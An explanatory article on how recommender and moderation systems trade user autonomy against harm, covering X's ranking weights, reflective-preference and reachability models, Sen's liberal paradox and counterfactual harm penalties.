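# Weighing user autonomy against harm in recommender and moderation systems

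## What recommender and moderation systems decide, and what autonomy and harm mean

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each of many candidate items and ranks the items by a score. A moderation system is the set of rules, classifiers and human reviewers that decides whether to leave an item alone, put it behind a warning, show it to fewer people or remove it. Social media feeds and video sites use both, usually so closely joined that a user cannot tell which one kept a post out of sight.

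Recommender and moderation systems both handle material that people have asked for but that may hurt them or someone else. If a person follows accounts about dieting, a platform that withholds some of the posts partly overrides that person's choice, but it bears some responsibility for the results if it withholds nothing. Philosophers discuss the moral side of this problem in terms of autonomy and paternalism. The problem is also mathematical, because a feed that serves millions of people can only apply a policy that somebody has turned into scores, weights and cut-offs.

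### The path of a post

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) describe in four steps in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing partly on their own work at several platforms. A moderation process first removes items that break the platform's policies. Candidate generation then narrows a pool of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking scores each candidate. Re-ranking compares the high scorers with one another so that a single topic or source does not fill the feed.

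X, formerly Twitter, offers unusual detail on how this works in practice, because the company has published large parts of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed one post through the 2025 version: a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for a viewer who does not follow that person. When the viewer opens the "For You" feed, the software collects about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. It drops posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post: that the viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

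score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(reply) + w₃ · Pr(repost) + …

The post is a reply from a stranger, so the code's default settings multiply its score by 0.75 twice, once for each of those facts, leaving 0.5625 of the original. Filters for gore, adult content, spam and violence come next, if X has switched them on. Posts that pass go into the feed along with advertisements.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that estimating the probabilities in the weighted sum is forecasting, while setting the weights is the platform's judgement. Forecasts can be checked against later data, but no data can establish that a reply is worth 27 likes. X's 2023 code used that ratio, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply at 5.0.

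A change of that size can reorder a feed even if the posts, the viewer and the forecasts stay the same. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Under the 2023 weights, the first scores 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185 and the second 0.150 + 0.0135 = 0.1635, so the first ranks higher. If the reply weight falls to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.100 and 0.155, and the second ranks higher.

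Weights can also be negative. X's system predicts the chance that the viewer will block or mute the author or report the post, and each of these predictions lowers the post's score, according to the documentation released with its code in May (X, 2026). Other systems subtract points for the kind of content an item contains, regardless of how the viewer is likely to react. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that adds 10 times the probability of a share, and subtracts 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. The probability that an item belongs to a category such as clickbait comes from a classifier, a model trained to recognise that category. A classifier for harmful content produces the harm probability, p, which is its estimate of how likely a given item is to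 be harmful.

The pipeline also applies some limits set by the viewer and others set by the platform. Before scoring, X's software removes posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted and posts containing words the viewer has muted. After the software selects the top posts, a separate platform filter removes spam, violence and gore. Only the platform's limits can go against what the viewer wants.

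Outsiders have had trouble checking such systems. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where the running software depended on something X had not released, including the ranking weights in use and the definitions of labels that X's Grok language model attached to posts. X's August 2026 release did include the parameters that weight different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

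### From a warning to removal

Removal is the moderation action people notice most, but platforms also have milder ones. They can label a post, put it behind a warning screen that the viewer can click through, or restrict it to adults. They can also demote it, which means showing it to fewer people or lower in the feed without taking it down. In the strongest form of demotion, the post stays on the author's own page but never appears in anyone's recommendations. The next step is removal, and the platform may suspend the account for repeated breaches.

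That order runs from mild to severe for the author, but it is less clear for the viewer's freedom to choose. Demotion can interfere with that freedom more than a warning screen does. A viewer can click through a warning screen, which gives some reason for caution and leaves the decision to them. A demoted post is still available in principle, but a viewer who does not know it exists has no reason to look for it.

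Platforms have begun to disclose some of this, mostly to authors. In a statement that Social Media Today reproduced, X announced a tool that shows people the labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. The tool does not list other people's posts that demotion kept out of the user's feed.

### Expected utility, objectives and constraints

Nobody knows in advance how a post will affect a particular viewer, so any rule for choosing posts has to deal with uncertainty. The standard tool is expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A video with a 90% chance of pleasing the viewer (worth 1) and a 10% chance of upsetting them badly (worth −4) has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. A duller video that is certain to be worth 0.6 scores higher,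 even though the first video would be better nine times out of ten.

An objective is a quantity that a system maximizes, and a constraint is a condition that the result must satisfy no matter how much that lowers the objective. In a recommender, the ranking score is an objective, and the numeric "guardrails" that Stray and colleagues describe work as constraints. For example, a team that has made recommendations more diverse may limit how much later product changes can reduce that diversity.

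A system can subtract predicted harm in its objective or limit it with a constraint. When harm is subtracted, enough predicted enjoyment can always outweigh a little more of it, and the weights determine how much is enough. A constraint adds no penalty for harm below the limit, but the system cannot exceed that limit however much enjoyment it predicts. A designer can combine the two methods, and then has to choose both the weights and the limit.

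### Autonomy

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe autonomy as self-rule, which includes working out what matters to you and making the important decisions in your life accordingly. On their account, everyone has a weighty duty to respect autonomy, but a more stringent duty can override it. Interference also varies in seriousness, from hindering someone's religious practice, which is grave, to a red traffic light, which is hardly a violation at all. On this view, adults with developed capacities have the full right to run their own lives, while children have a right to take part in decisions about theirs. Protecting a child from a harmful video is therefore easier to justify than protecting an adult from one.

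Clicks often don't reveal what people want for themselves. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, which are about what we want to want. Someone may open every fasting video that appears and wish they didn't want to watch them. A person's reflective preferences are those they would endorse on consideration, and Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate these preferences because the systems learn from uninformative behavioural signals.

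This makes it harder to say when a platform is interfering with a user. Withholding the fasting videos goes against the user's clicks but may serve their reflective preference. If the user has thought about it and does want the videos, withholding them goes against both, and the platform usually has no good way to tell. Formal models of autonomy have to include some assumption about how clicks relate to reflective preferences.

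Settings that let users choose for themselves can give them a sense of control that doesn't match the control they have. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that placebo controls may raise satisfaction without changing anything, and that users may fail to notice even large effects from controls that work.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

People disagree about which content is harmful, and moderation systems mostly do not reflect this disagreement. According to *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), users usually have little or no say over the rules. Fixed categories of harm make enforcement easier and more consistent, but according to the same paper, they also risk leaving up content that some people experience as harmful and suppressing content that others consider harmless. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) adds that users increasingly want finer control over their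 exposure than these categories allow.

However harm is defined, it matters who suffers it. Self-regarding harm falls on the user who chose the content, as when a viewer copies a dangerous diet or loses sleep to videos they keep opening. Other-regarding harm falls on someone else. Stray and colleagues give the example of Myanmar, where the military spread hate speech and disinformation against the Rohingya minority on social media. The Rohingya were at risk whether or not they used social media, and other people's wish to see the posts could not count as the Rohingya's consent.

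Only self-regarding harm raises the question of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good. A platform that removes a post containing a stranger's home address restricts its readers for the stranger's sake. The removal may still be wrong if the danger was slight or the information was of public importance, but that is a question of how to weigh some people's interests against other people's. When a platform hides a diet video from an adult who wants it, the competing interests belong to the same person, and the platform has replaced that person's judgement of their own good with its own.

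Many cases involve harm to both the user and others. False claims about a vaccine can endanger the reader who believes them and the people that reader later infects. A viewer who reposts a risky challenge spreads it to people who were not looking for it. In such cases, a platform can justify some interference by the harm to others alone, and it needs a paternalist argument only for interference beyond that.

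### Three posts for one user

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an adult follows diet and fitness accounts, and the recommender has three candidate posts for the top of their feed. Each post has a value score, v, which is its estimated worth to the user, leaving harm aside, and a harm probability, p.

| Post | Value score (v) | Harm probability (p) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a recipe | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1 |
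| B: an extreme-fasting challenge | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| C: a story of recovery from an eating disorder | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the classifier is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 posts it scores at 0.20 are harmful. Severity is the size of the harm if a post is harmful. We set it to 1 for all three, so expected harm, which is probability times severity, equals p. We also assume that any harm falls only on this user. The table can't include how much value is worth giving up to avoid a unit of harm, because that is not a fact about the posts.

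Sorting by value gives B, C, A. Sorting from safest to most dangerous gives the reverse, A, C, B. No ordering can satisfy both aims, so the system needs a rule for trading value against safety.

With Post B, respecting the user's choice conflicts with protecting them. It is the post the system predicts this user would most like to see, and also the one most likely to hurt them. Stray and colleagues describe a starker conflict, in which a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether it would then be reasonable, or even obligatory, to override that person's stated wish to see the videos. The user in the Post B example has shown no sign of a disorder, so the case for intervening is weaker, but a classifier that scores only the post cannot take that into account.

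Post C is a harmless story, but it mentions fasting and weight loss, and the classifier partly mistakes it for promotion of the behaviour it warns against. If the system acted on that mistake, it would produce a false positive by treating a harmless item as harmful. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), citing work by Golbeck, reports that recommenders may associate content that promotes eating disorders with content about recovery, and so make harmful recommendations. Promotion that passes as a recovery story is a false negative, a harmful item treated as harmless. A stricter rule will catch more of that promotion but will also hide more stories like C, some of them from people who are trying to recover.

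## Three ways to put autonomy into a formal model

Before a system can weigh autonomy against harm, someone has to decide what counts as autonomy. One definition is that a feed respects people's autonomy if it gives them what they would want on reflection. Another is that people must be able to change what the feed shows them by their own actions. A third is that some decisions belong to the user, whatever anyone else prefers. The choice affects the mathematics because a designer can add satisfied preferences to a ranking score and trade them against other factors, while a right usually limits what the system may do at all.

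### Satisfying reflective preferences

In economics, revealed preferences are preferences inferred from behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that relies on revealed preferences to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

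Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self, which reacts to each item as it appears, and a considered self, which thinks ahead about the whole visit. They assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's real ones, and all the model's conclusions about welfare depend on this assumption.

The user looks at one item after another. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each of these is worth b on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self can keep the visit going after that. With probability m, an item is "moreish" enough that the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Once the considered self has had enough, the visit therefore runs on for an average of m/(1 − m) more items, each of which costs W and brings nothing.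 Adding the two phases gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

welfare = (b − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative.

This example uses invented values of b = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The considered self wants ten items per visit and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens to the user as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

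| Moreishness (m) | Unwanted items per visit | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if the user came | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest at m = 5/6, where the user's welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that session length always peaks at zero welfare when only moreishness varies. As long as welfare is above zero, the platform can lengthen the session by raising m. Once welfare reaches zero, any further increase makes the user quit altogether, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

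Longer sessions can also reflect higher welfare, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether a long session was good for the user. The 14-item session in the table leaves the user with a welfare of 1. Content with no moreishness could also produce a 14-item session if it held the considered self's interest for that long, and welfare would then be 7.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose b rises with moreishness, so that b = 1.5 + 0.4m. Welfare then rises from 5 at m = 0 to 6 at m = 0.5, so a designer who removed all the moreishness would leave this user slightly worse off than at m = 0.5. Beyond that, welfare falls to zero just under m = 0.9. Sessions are longest at that point, at nearly 19 items, so a designer who maximized engagement would leave the user with no net benefit.

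The platform in the model aims to make its users happy but misreads the evidence, so the problem can arise without greed. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed purely for the user's sake would make the same mistake if it learned from the user's clicks. The model simplifies a good deal. For example, it draws every item from the same distribution, and it holds tastes fixed, so it cannot represent recommendations that change what people want.

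### Stated preferences on Twitter and X

Researchers can measure the gap between behaviour and considered preference, at least roughly, by asking people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

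The chronological tweets reflected whom people chose to follow. People may want only some of the posts from an account they follow, so the question about each tweet added information about their preferences.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Both differences are small, but Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the company had reason to think that people preferred it. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and readers felt worse about the other side after reading them.

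Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by stated preference, scoring 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Part of what people say they want seems to be to hear less from those they disagree with. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side, but the algorithm had picked half of these tweets for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

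The Stanford-led study *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked about 19 basic human values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

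The study compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. For posts by the accounts people followed, the average correlation was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the algorithm amplified, it was −0.150. The table shows these correlations by party and adds those for posts that people reacted to.

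| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A replication gave −0.199 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.037 for Republicans, so the mismatch may be a problem mainly for Democrats.

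Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead X's algorithm to show people posts they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts to argue with them, the system learns to show more posts of that kind. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it causally, and the figures for people's own reactions come from 961 events by 149 participants. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, overstates the finding when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values.

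X has since changed its system. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that X had once favoured replies and wrote that it no longer did. Bier said that X multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

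People may want to see a post even if it conflicts with their values. Someone who cares about tolerance, for example, may think it worthwhile to answer intolerant posts. Epstein speculated to 404 Media that many people want to see a range of content, although that wish is not among the 19 values.

Following people's considered wishes may also make a feed less fun. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations matching what people ideally wanted with recommendations matching what they actually wanted. People were less likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that judged the two by clicks or enjoyment would therefore pick the one that users themselves later judged worse.

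Reflective preferences enter a ranking formula as a term in a sum. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes software that lets people put a weight on each of Schwartz's values and combines these weights with estimates of how strongly a post expresses each value. In the simplest version, if a user sets caring at 2 and dominance at −1, a post that expresses caring at 0.5 and dominance at 0.2 would score 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. A platform could also use stated preferences to correct the value score, v. In either case, a large enough value for another term, such as predicted engagement or expected harm, can outweigh what the user reflectively wants.

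Another difficulty is that people do not always have a reflective preference for a survey to measure. In Brown's example, an unhappy lawyer realizes that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Asking users "do you want to see posts like this?" may likewise help create the answer.

The other difficulty with this first measure is that people can get what they want without governing themselves. A feed that satisfied every reflective preference while the user did nothing would score perfectly. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, describes Alice, who scrolls through photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, sees an advertisement and buys tickets for a band she vaguely likes. For Graff, an autonomous decision has to respond to genuine reasons that fit the person's wider commitments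 and plans. Alice's later endorsement of the purchase would not settle whether she made it autonomously. Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly treat the exercise of autonomy as part of autonomy itself, so a person who can govern themselves but never does lacks part of it.

### What a user can reach

Reachability gives more weight to what the user does. Instead of predicting what people will want, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, ask what they could get the system to show them. An item is reachable if some change that a user could make to their own ratings would lead the system to recommend it. For user u and item i, the problem is:

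minimize cost(r; rᵤ) over all r in M(rᵤ), subject to i being in π(r)

Here rᵤ is the user's current list of ratings, M(rᵤ) contains every list they could change it to, and π(r) is the set of items the system recommends in response to r. Depending on the system, the user may be able to edit old ratings or only rate a new batch of items. Item i is unreachable if no list in M(rᵤ) leads the system to recommend it. Otherwise, the minimum cost measures how far the user must depart from their current ratings, or from the ratings the system predicts they would give to new items.

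Dean and colleagues define a user's recourse as the percentage of unseen items that the user can reach. They define the availability of items in a system as the percentage that at least one user can reach.

An item can become unreachable without anyone intending it. Suppose a system calculates two non-negative numbers from each user's ratings, x for interest in cooking and y for interest in exercise. It predicts that the user will rate a recipe at x, a running guide at y and a story of recovery from an eating disorder at 0.4x + 0.4y, and it recommends only the item with the highest predicted rating. It will never recommend the story, because the story's predicted rating is at most 0.8 times the larger of x and y, and either the recipe or the running guide is predicted to get that larger number.

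If the prediction for the story were 0.6x + 0.6y instead, someone equally interested in cooking and exercise would see it. Other users might still be unable to reach it. Suppose years of rating recipes have fixed a user's x at 4, and new ratings can raise y to at most 2. The prediction for the story is then at most 3.6, which is below the recipe's 4. If new ratings could raise y to 3, the story would get 4.2 and come first.

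Dean and colleagues prove a general rule for systems that, like this one, make linear predictions and recommend one item at a time. Each item is a point, and the available items are those at the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points (and, in their definition, zero). At (0.4, 0.4), the story is unavailable because it lies inside the triangle formed by zero, the recipe at (1, 0) and the running guide at (0, 1). At (0.6, 0.6), it is available because it lies outside that triangle and becomes a corner of a larger shape.

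They then audited models trained on MovieLens, a public dataset of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. A model that described each film with 16 numbers made only about 60% of films available to users with fewer than 100 films in their history. Models that used 256 or 512 numbers made about 99% available. The audit can miss some reachable films, so the 60% is a lower bound. The films it counted as unavailable tended to have fewer and lower ratings. This might be hard to reverse, since a film that is never recommended is less likely to attract new ratings.

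Users can reach every available film if they can change as many ratings as the model has dimensions, on films that are different enough from one another. More detailed models have more dimensions, so this takes more ratings. In the experiments, the detailed models therefore gave more recourse to users with long histories, while the simpler ones gave more to users with short histories. When users could only react to five new films, five random films gave them slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings.

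Moderation affects reachability directly. Removing a post makes it unreachable for everyone, and demoting it strongly enough can do the same. Suppose a harm classifier mistakes the recovery story for promotion of eating disorders, and the system halves the story's predicted score from 0.6x + 0.6y to 0.3x + 0.3y. The new score is at most 0.6 times the larger of x and y, so no user can bring the story to the top, even though the platform has not removed it.

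Dean and colleagues suggest adding reachability to a model's training as either a constraint or a penalty. A constraint might require each item that moderation has left up to be reachable by at least one user, however little engagement the item would bring. A penalty would add the difficulty of reaching items to the training objective, so a platform could accept worse recourse in exchange for better predictions.

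Even full recourse may be of little practical use. Users may not know that an item exists or which ratings would bring it up. They may also have to misreport their tastes, as the cook in the example can get the story only by overrating exercise posts. The measure counts a dangerous fasting challenge the same as a recovery story because it reflects only whether users can reach an item, regardless of its value. It is also harder to apply to large modern feeds, which learn more from watching and clicking than from ratings. Dean and colleagues note, however, that sampling can give a lower bound even for a system whose workings are hidden.

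### Asking people how autonomous they feel

In the 2020 position paper *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Lav Varshney argues that designers could use established methods from psychology to define and measure respect for autonomy in recommenders. The methods come from self-determination theory, which holds that autonomy is a basic psychological need, along with competence and relatedness. They include questionnaires in which people rate how free they feel to act in their own way, or how pressured they feel.

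Researchers can use a questionnaire score to compare two versions of a feed without access to the code, and to detect pressure that doesn't show up in ratings. A designer could add the average score to an objective or set a minimum for it. But Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish a person's sense of autonomy, which can be mistaken, from autonomy itself. A platform that optimized only the score might therefore save money by providing placebo controls instead of working ones.

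### A right to decide

People often have preferences about what others read, and many moderation disputes involve them. For example, a user may want a platform to remove posts that would never appear in their own feed. Measures of one person's satisfaction or reach do not determine whose preference should count in such a case.

The economist Amartya Sen took up this problem in a 1970 paper, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. Sen considered rules that take everyone's preferences and produce a ranking for society, and set three conditions:

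- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule has to work for every possible combination of individual preferences.
- **The weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have at least one pair of options over which their own preference settles society's ranking, whichever way it goes.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give society a best option, because for some preferences the ranking forms a cycle.

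Sen's example has two people, here called the prude and the enthusiast, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let the enthusiast read it. The enthusiast would most enjoy the prude having to read it, would next like to read it, and would least like nobody to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
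|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | nobody reads it | the prude reads it | the enthusiast reads it |
| The enthusiast | the prude reads it | the enthusiast reads it | nobody reads it |

Minimal liberalism lets each person decide about their own reading. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude's preference settles it, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude". If the choice is between the enthusiast and nobody, the enthusiast's preference settles it, so "the enthusiast" ranks above "nobody". Both of them prefer the prude to read it rather than the enthusiast, so by the Pareto principle "the prude" ranks above "the enthusiast". Putting these together:

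the prude > the enthusiast > nobody > the prude

Whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher.

A platform can escape the circle by adding up preferences, but it then gives up the rights. If each person's best option gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, then "the prude reads it" gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, "nobody reads it" gets 2 and "the enthusiast reads it" gets 1. The platform would therefore show the book to the prude, the one person who does not want to read it.

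Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. In Nozick's account, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and any social ranking applies only to the options that remain. The prude leaves the book alone and the enthusiast reads it, so society has no choice left to make and no circle arises. Nozick's approach accepts this outcome even though both would have preferred that the prude read the book instead.

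In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), Allan Gibbard kept the social ranking and the Pareto principle but let people waive their rights. Under his proposal, a person's right lapses if using it would set off a chain of moves, each backed by another person's right or by unanimous preference, that leaves that person with something they like no better than what they started with. Suppose the prude is due to read the book and insists on the right not to. Nobody would then be reading it, so the enthusiast would use the right to read it, which is the prude's worst outcome. The prude therefore does better to waive the right. The remaining rankings put "the prude" above "the enthusiast" and "the enthusiast" above "nobody". These rankings no longer form a circle, and the prude reads the book.

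Under Gibbard's reply, the prude reads the book, which both people prefer to the enthusiast reading it. But the reply infers the waiver from their preferences and does not require them to have agreed to anything. Sen later objected that such a bargain would also be hard to enforce. Once the enthusiast had given up the book, the prude would rather not read it, and somebody would have to check what the prude was reading in private. Sen preferred to weaken the Pareto principle, because people who respect one another's rights may not want all their preferences about other people's lives to count. If the enthusiast asks society to disregard the wish to see the prude suffer through the novel, the unanimous preference no longer counts and the enthusiast reads it.

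Gibbard also showed that more extensive rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. In a version adapted to feeds, two friends each choose between feeds X and Y. The first wants to see the same feed as the second, and the second wants to see a different feed from the first. If both have X, the second prefers to switch to Y. The first then prefers to follow, the second to switch back to X, and the first to follow again, which returns both to X. A social ranking that respected all these preferences would be circular. On Nozick's account, each friend just picks a feed, and one of them may be disappointed.

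In a recommender, Nozick's version works as a hard constraint. For example, X's mute filter runs before scoring, so no amount of predicted engagement can bring a muted post back. Gibbard's version is a conditional constraint that applies unless the holder of the right would do better to waive it. A user who turns off a filter with an explicit switch has clearly waived the right. But a system that ignored someone's mute list because it inferred from their behaviour that they would be happier without it would be treating the right as waived when the user had not waived it.

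Both kinds of constraint protect choices however people made them. A user's impulsive choice of a fasting video at two in the morning counts as fully as one made after long thought. Rights also need boundaries, which Sen's theorem takes as given. What the enthusiast reads is plausibly their own business, but a right over one's own feed does not obviously cover posts that also put other people at risk, such as false claims about vaccines.

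## Measuring harm against what would have happened otherwise

People who want to limit a user's choice of feed usually cite harm as the reason, so a formal model needs to measure both autonomy and harm. In the three-post example, the expected harm of a post was the probability of harm times its severity. This calculation leaves out what the user would have seen instead. If they would have seen equally harmful material anyway, showing them the post may not increase harm.

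The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, says that an action harms a person if, on balance, they would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. The formula compares an action with a chosen default, which can be something other than doing nothing. The default might be a placebo when judging a drug, or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor.

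### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In the paper's main example, half of the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. The allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died.

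| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills ten of the 50 patients who would have recovered untreated. It also saves ten more of the patients who would have died untreated than Treatment 1 does, so the two treatments have equal recovery rates. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 because it never harms anyone. A system that scores treatments only by recovery rate would rate the two equally.

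### Harm, benefit and harm-penalised utility

For one person in one set of circumstances, the definitions are:

harm = max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

benefit = max(0, utility under the action − utility under the default)

The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the same person cannot have both a harm and a benefit above zero. Expected harm and expected benefit are averages over everything the decision-maker does not know, such as who has the allergy. If recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, then Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

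Richens and colleagues prove that these quantities always satisfy:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

For any one person, benefit minus harm is the difference between the two utilities, so average benefit minus average harm equals the difference in average utility. Here both treatments gain 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 over no treatment. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2.

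It follows that a system that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to extra harm as long as equal extra benefit comes with it. To make harm count for more, Richens and colleagues subtract it again, with a penalty weight λ:

V = U − λh

U is the person's utility, h is the harm and V is the harm-penalised utility. V is 0.8 for Treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2, so any λ above zero favours Treatment 1. Because U already counts the harm once, harm has 1 + λ times the weight of benefit in V. If Treatment 1 were unavailable, Treatment 2 would still beat no treatment, for which V is 0.5, as long as λ was below 3. At λ = 3, harm weighs four times as much as benefit, and the two cancel out because Treatment 2's benefit is four times its harm.

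Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which earlier researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. When the default was to give no drug, the best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day at λ = 0 to 17.3 mg at λ = 100. In the model, a dose somewhat below the best one could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. The harm figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, and the trials could not test those assumptions.

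### Aversion to harm and aversion to risk

Penalising harm can lead to the opposite choice from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

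A risk-averse assistant starts with the expected return and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which measures how widely returns spread. The table shows the resulting scores for a small and a larger multiple.

| Option | Variance weight 0.001 | Variance weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the investment by the best amount | 250 (5 times) | 50 (unchanged) |
| Make the trade | 100 | 60 |
| Cancel | 80 | 80 |

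The trade ranks second in both columns, and no variance weight would rank it first, although it leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. The variance penalty on the trade includes all the market swings that Alice would have faced without it.

The trade causes no harm relative to the default. Cancelling harms Alice whenever her investment would have returned more than $80. By the paper's formula, the expected harm of cancelling is about $51 and the expected benefit is about $31. The difference is the $20 of expected return she gives up. A harm-averse assistant therefore never cancels, but it is not always cautious. Until λ reaches about 12, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected return of $2,000 outweighs the penalty on an expected harm of about $158. If Alice were afraid of ruin, she would need a separate limit on losses.

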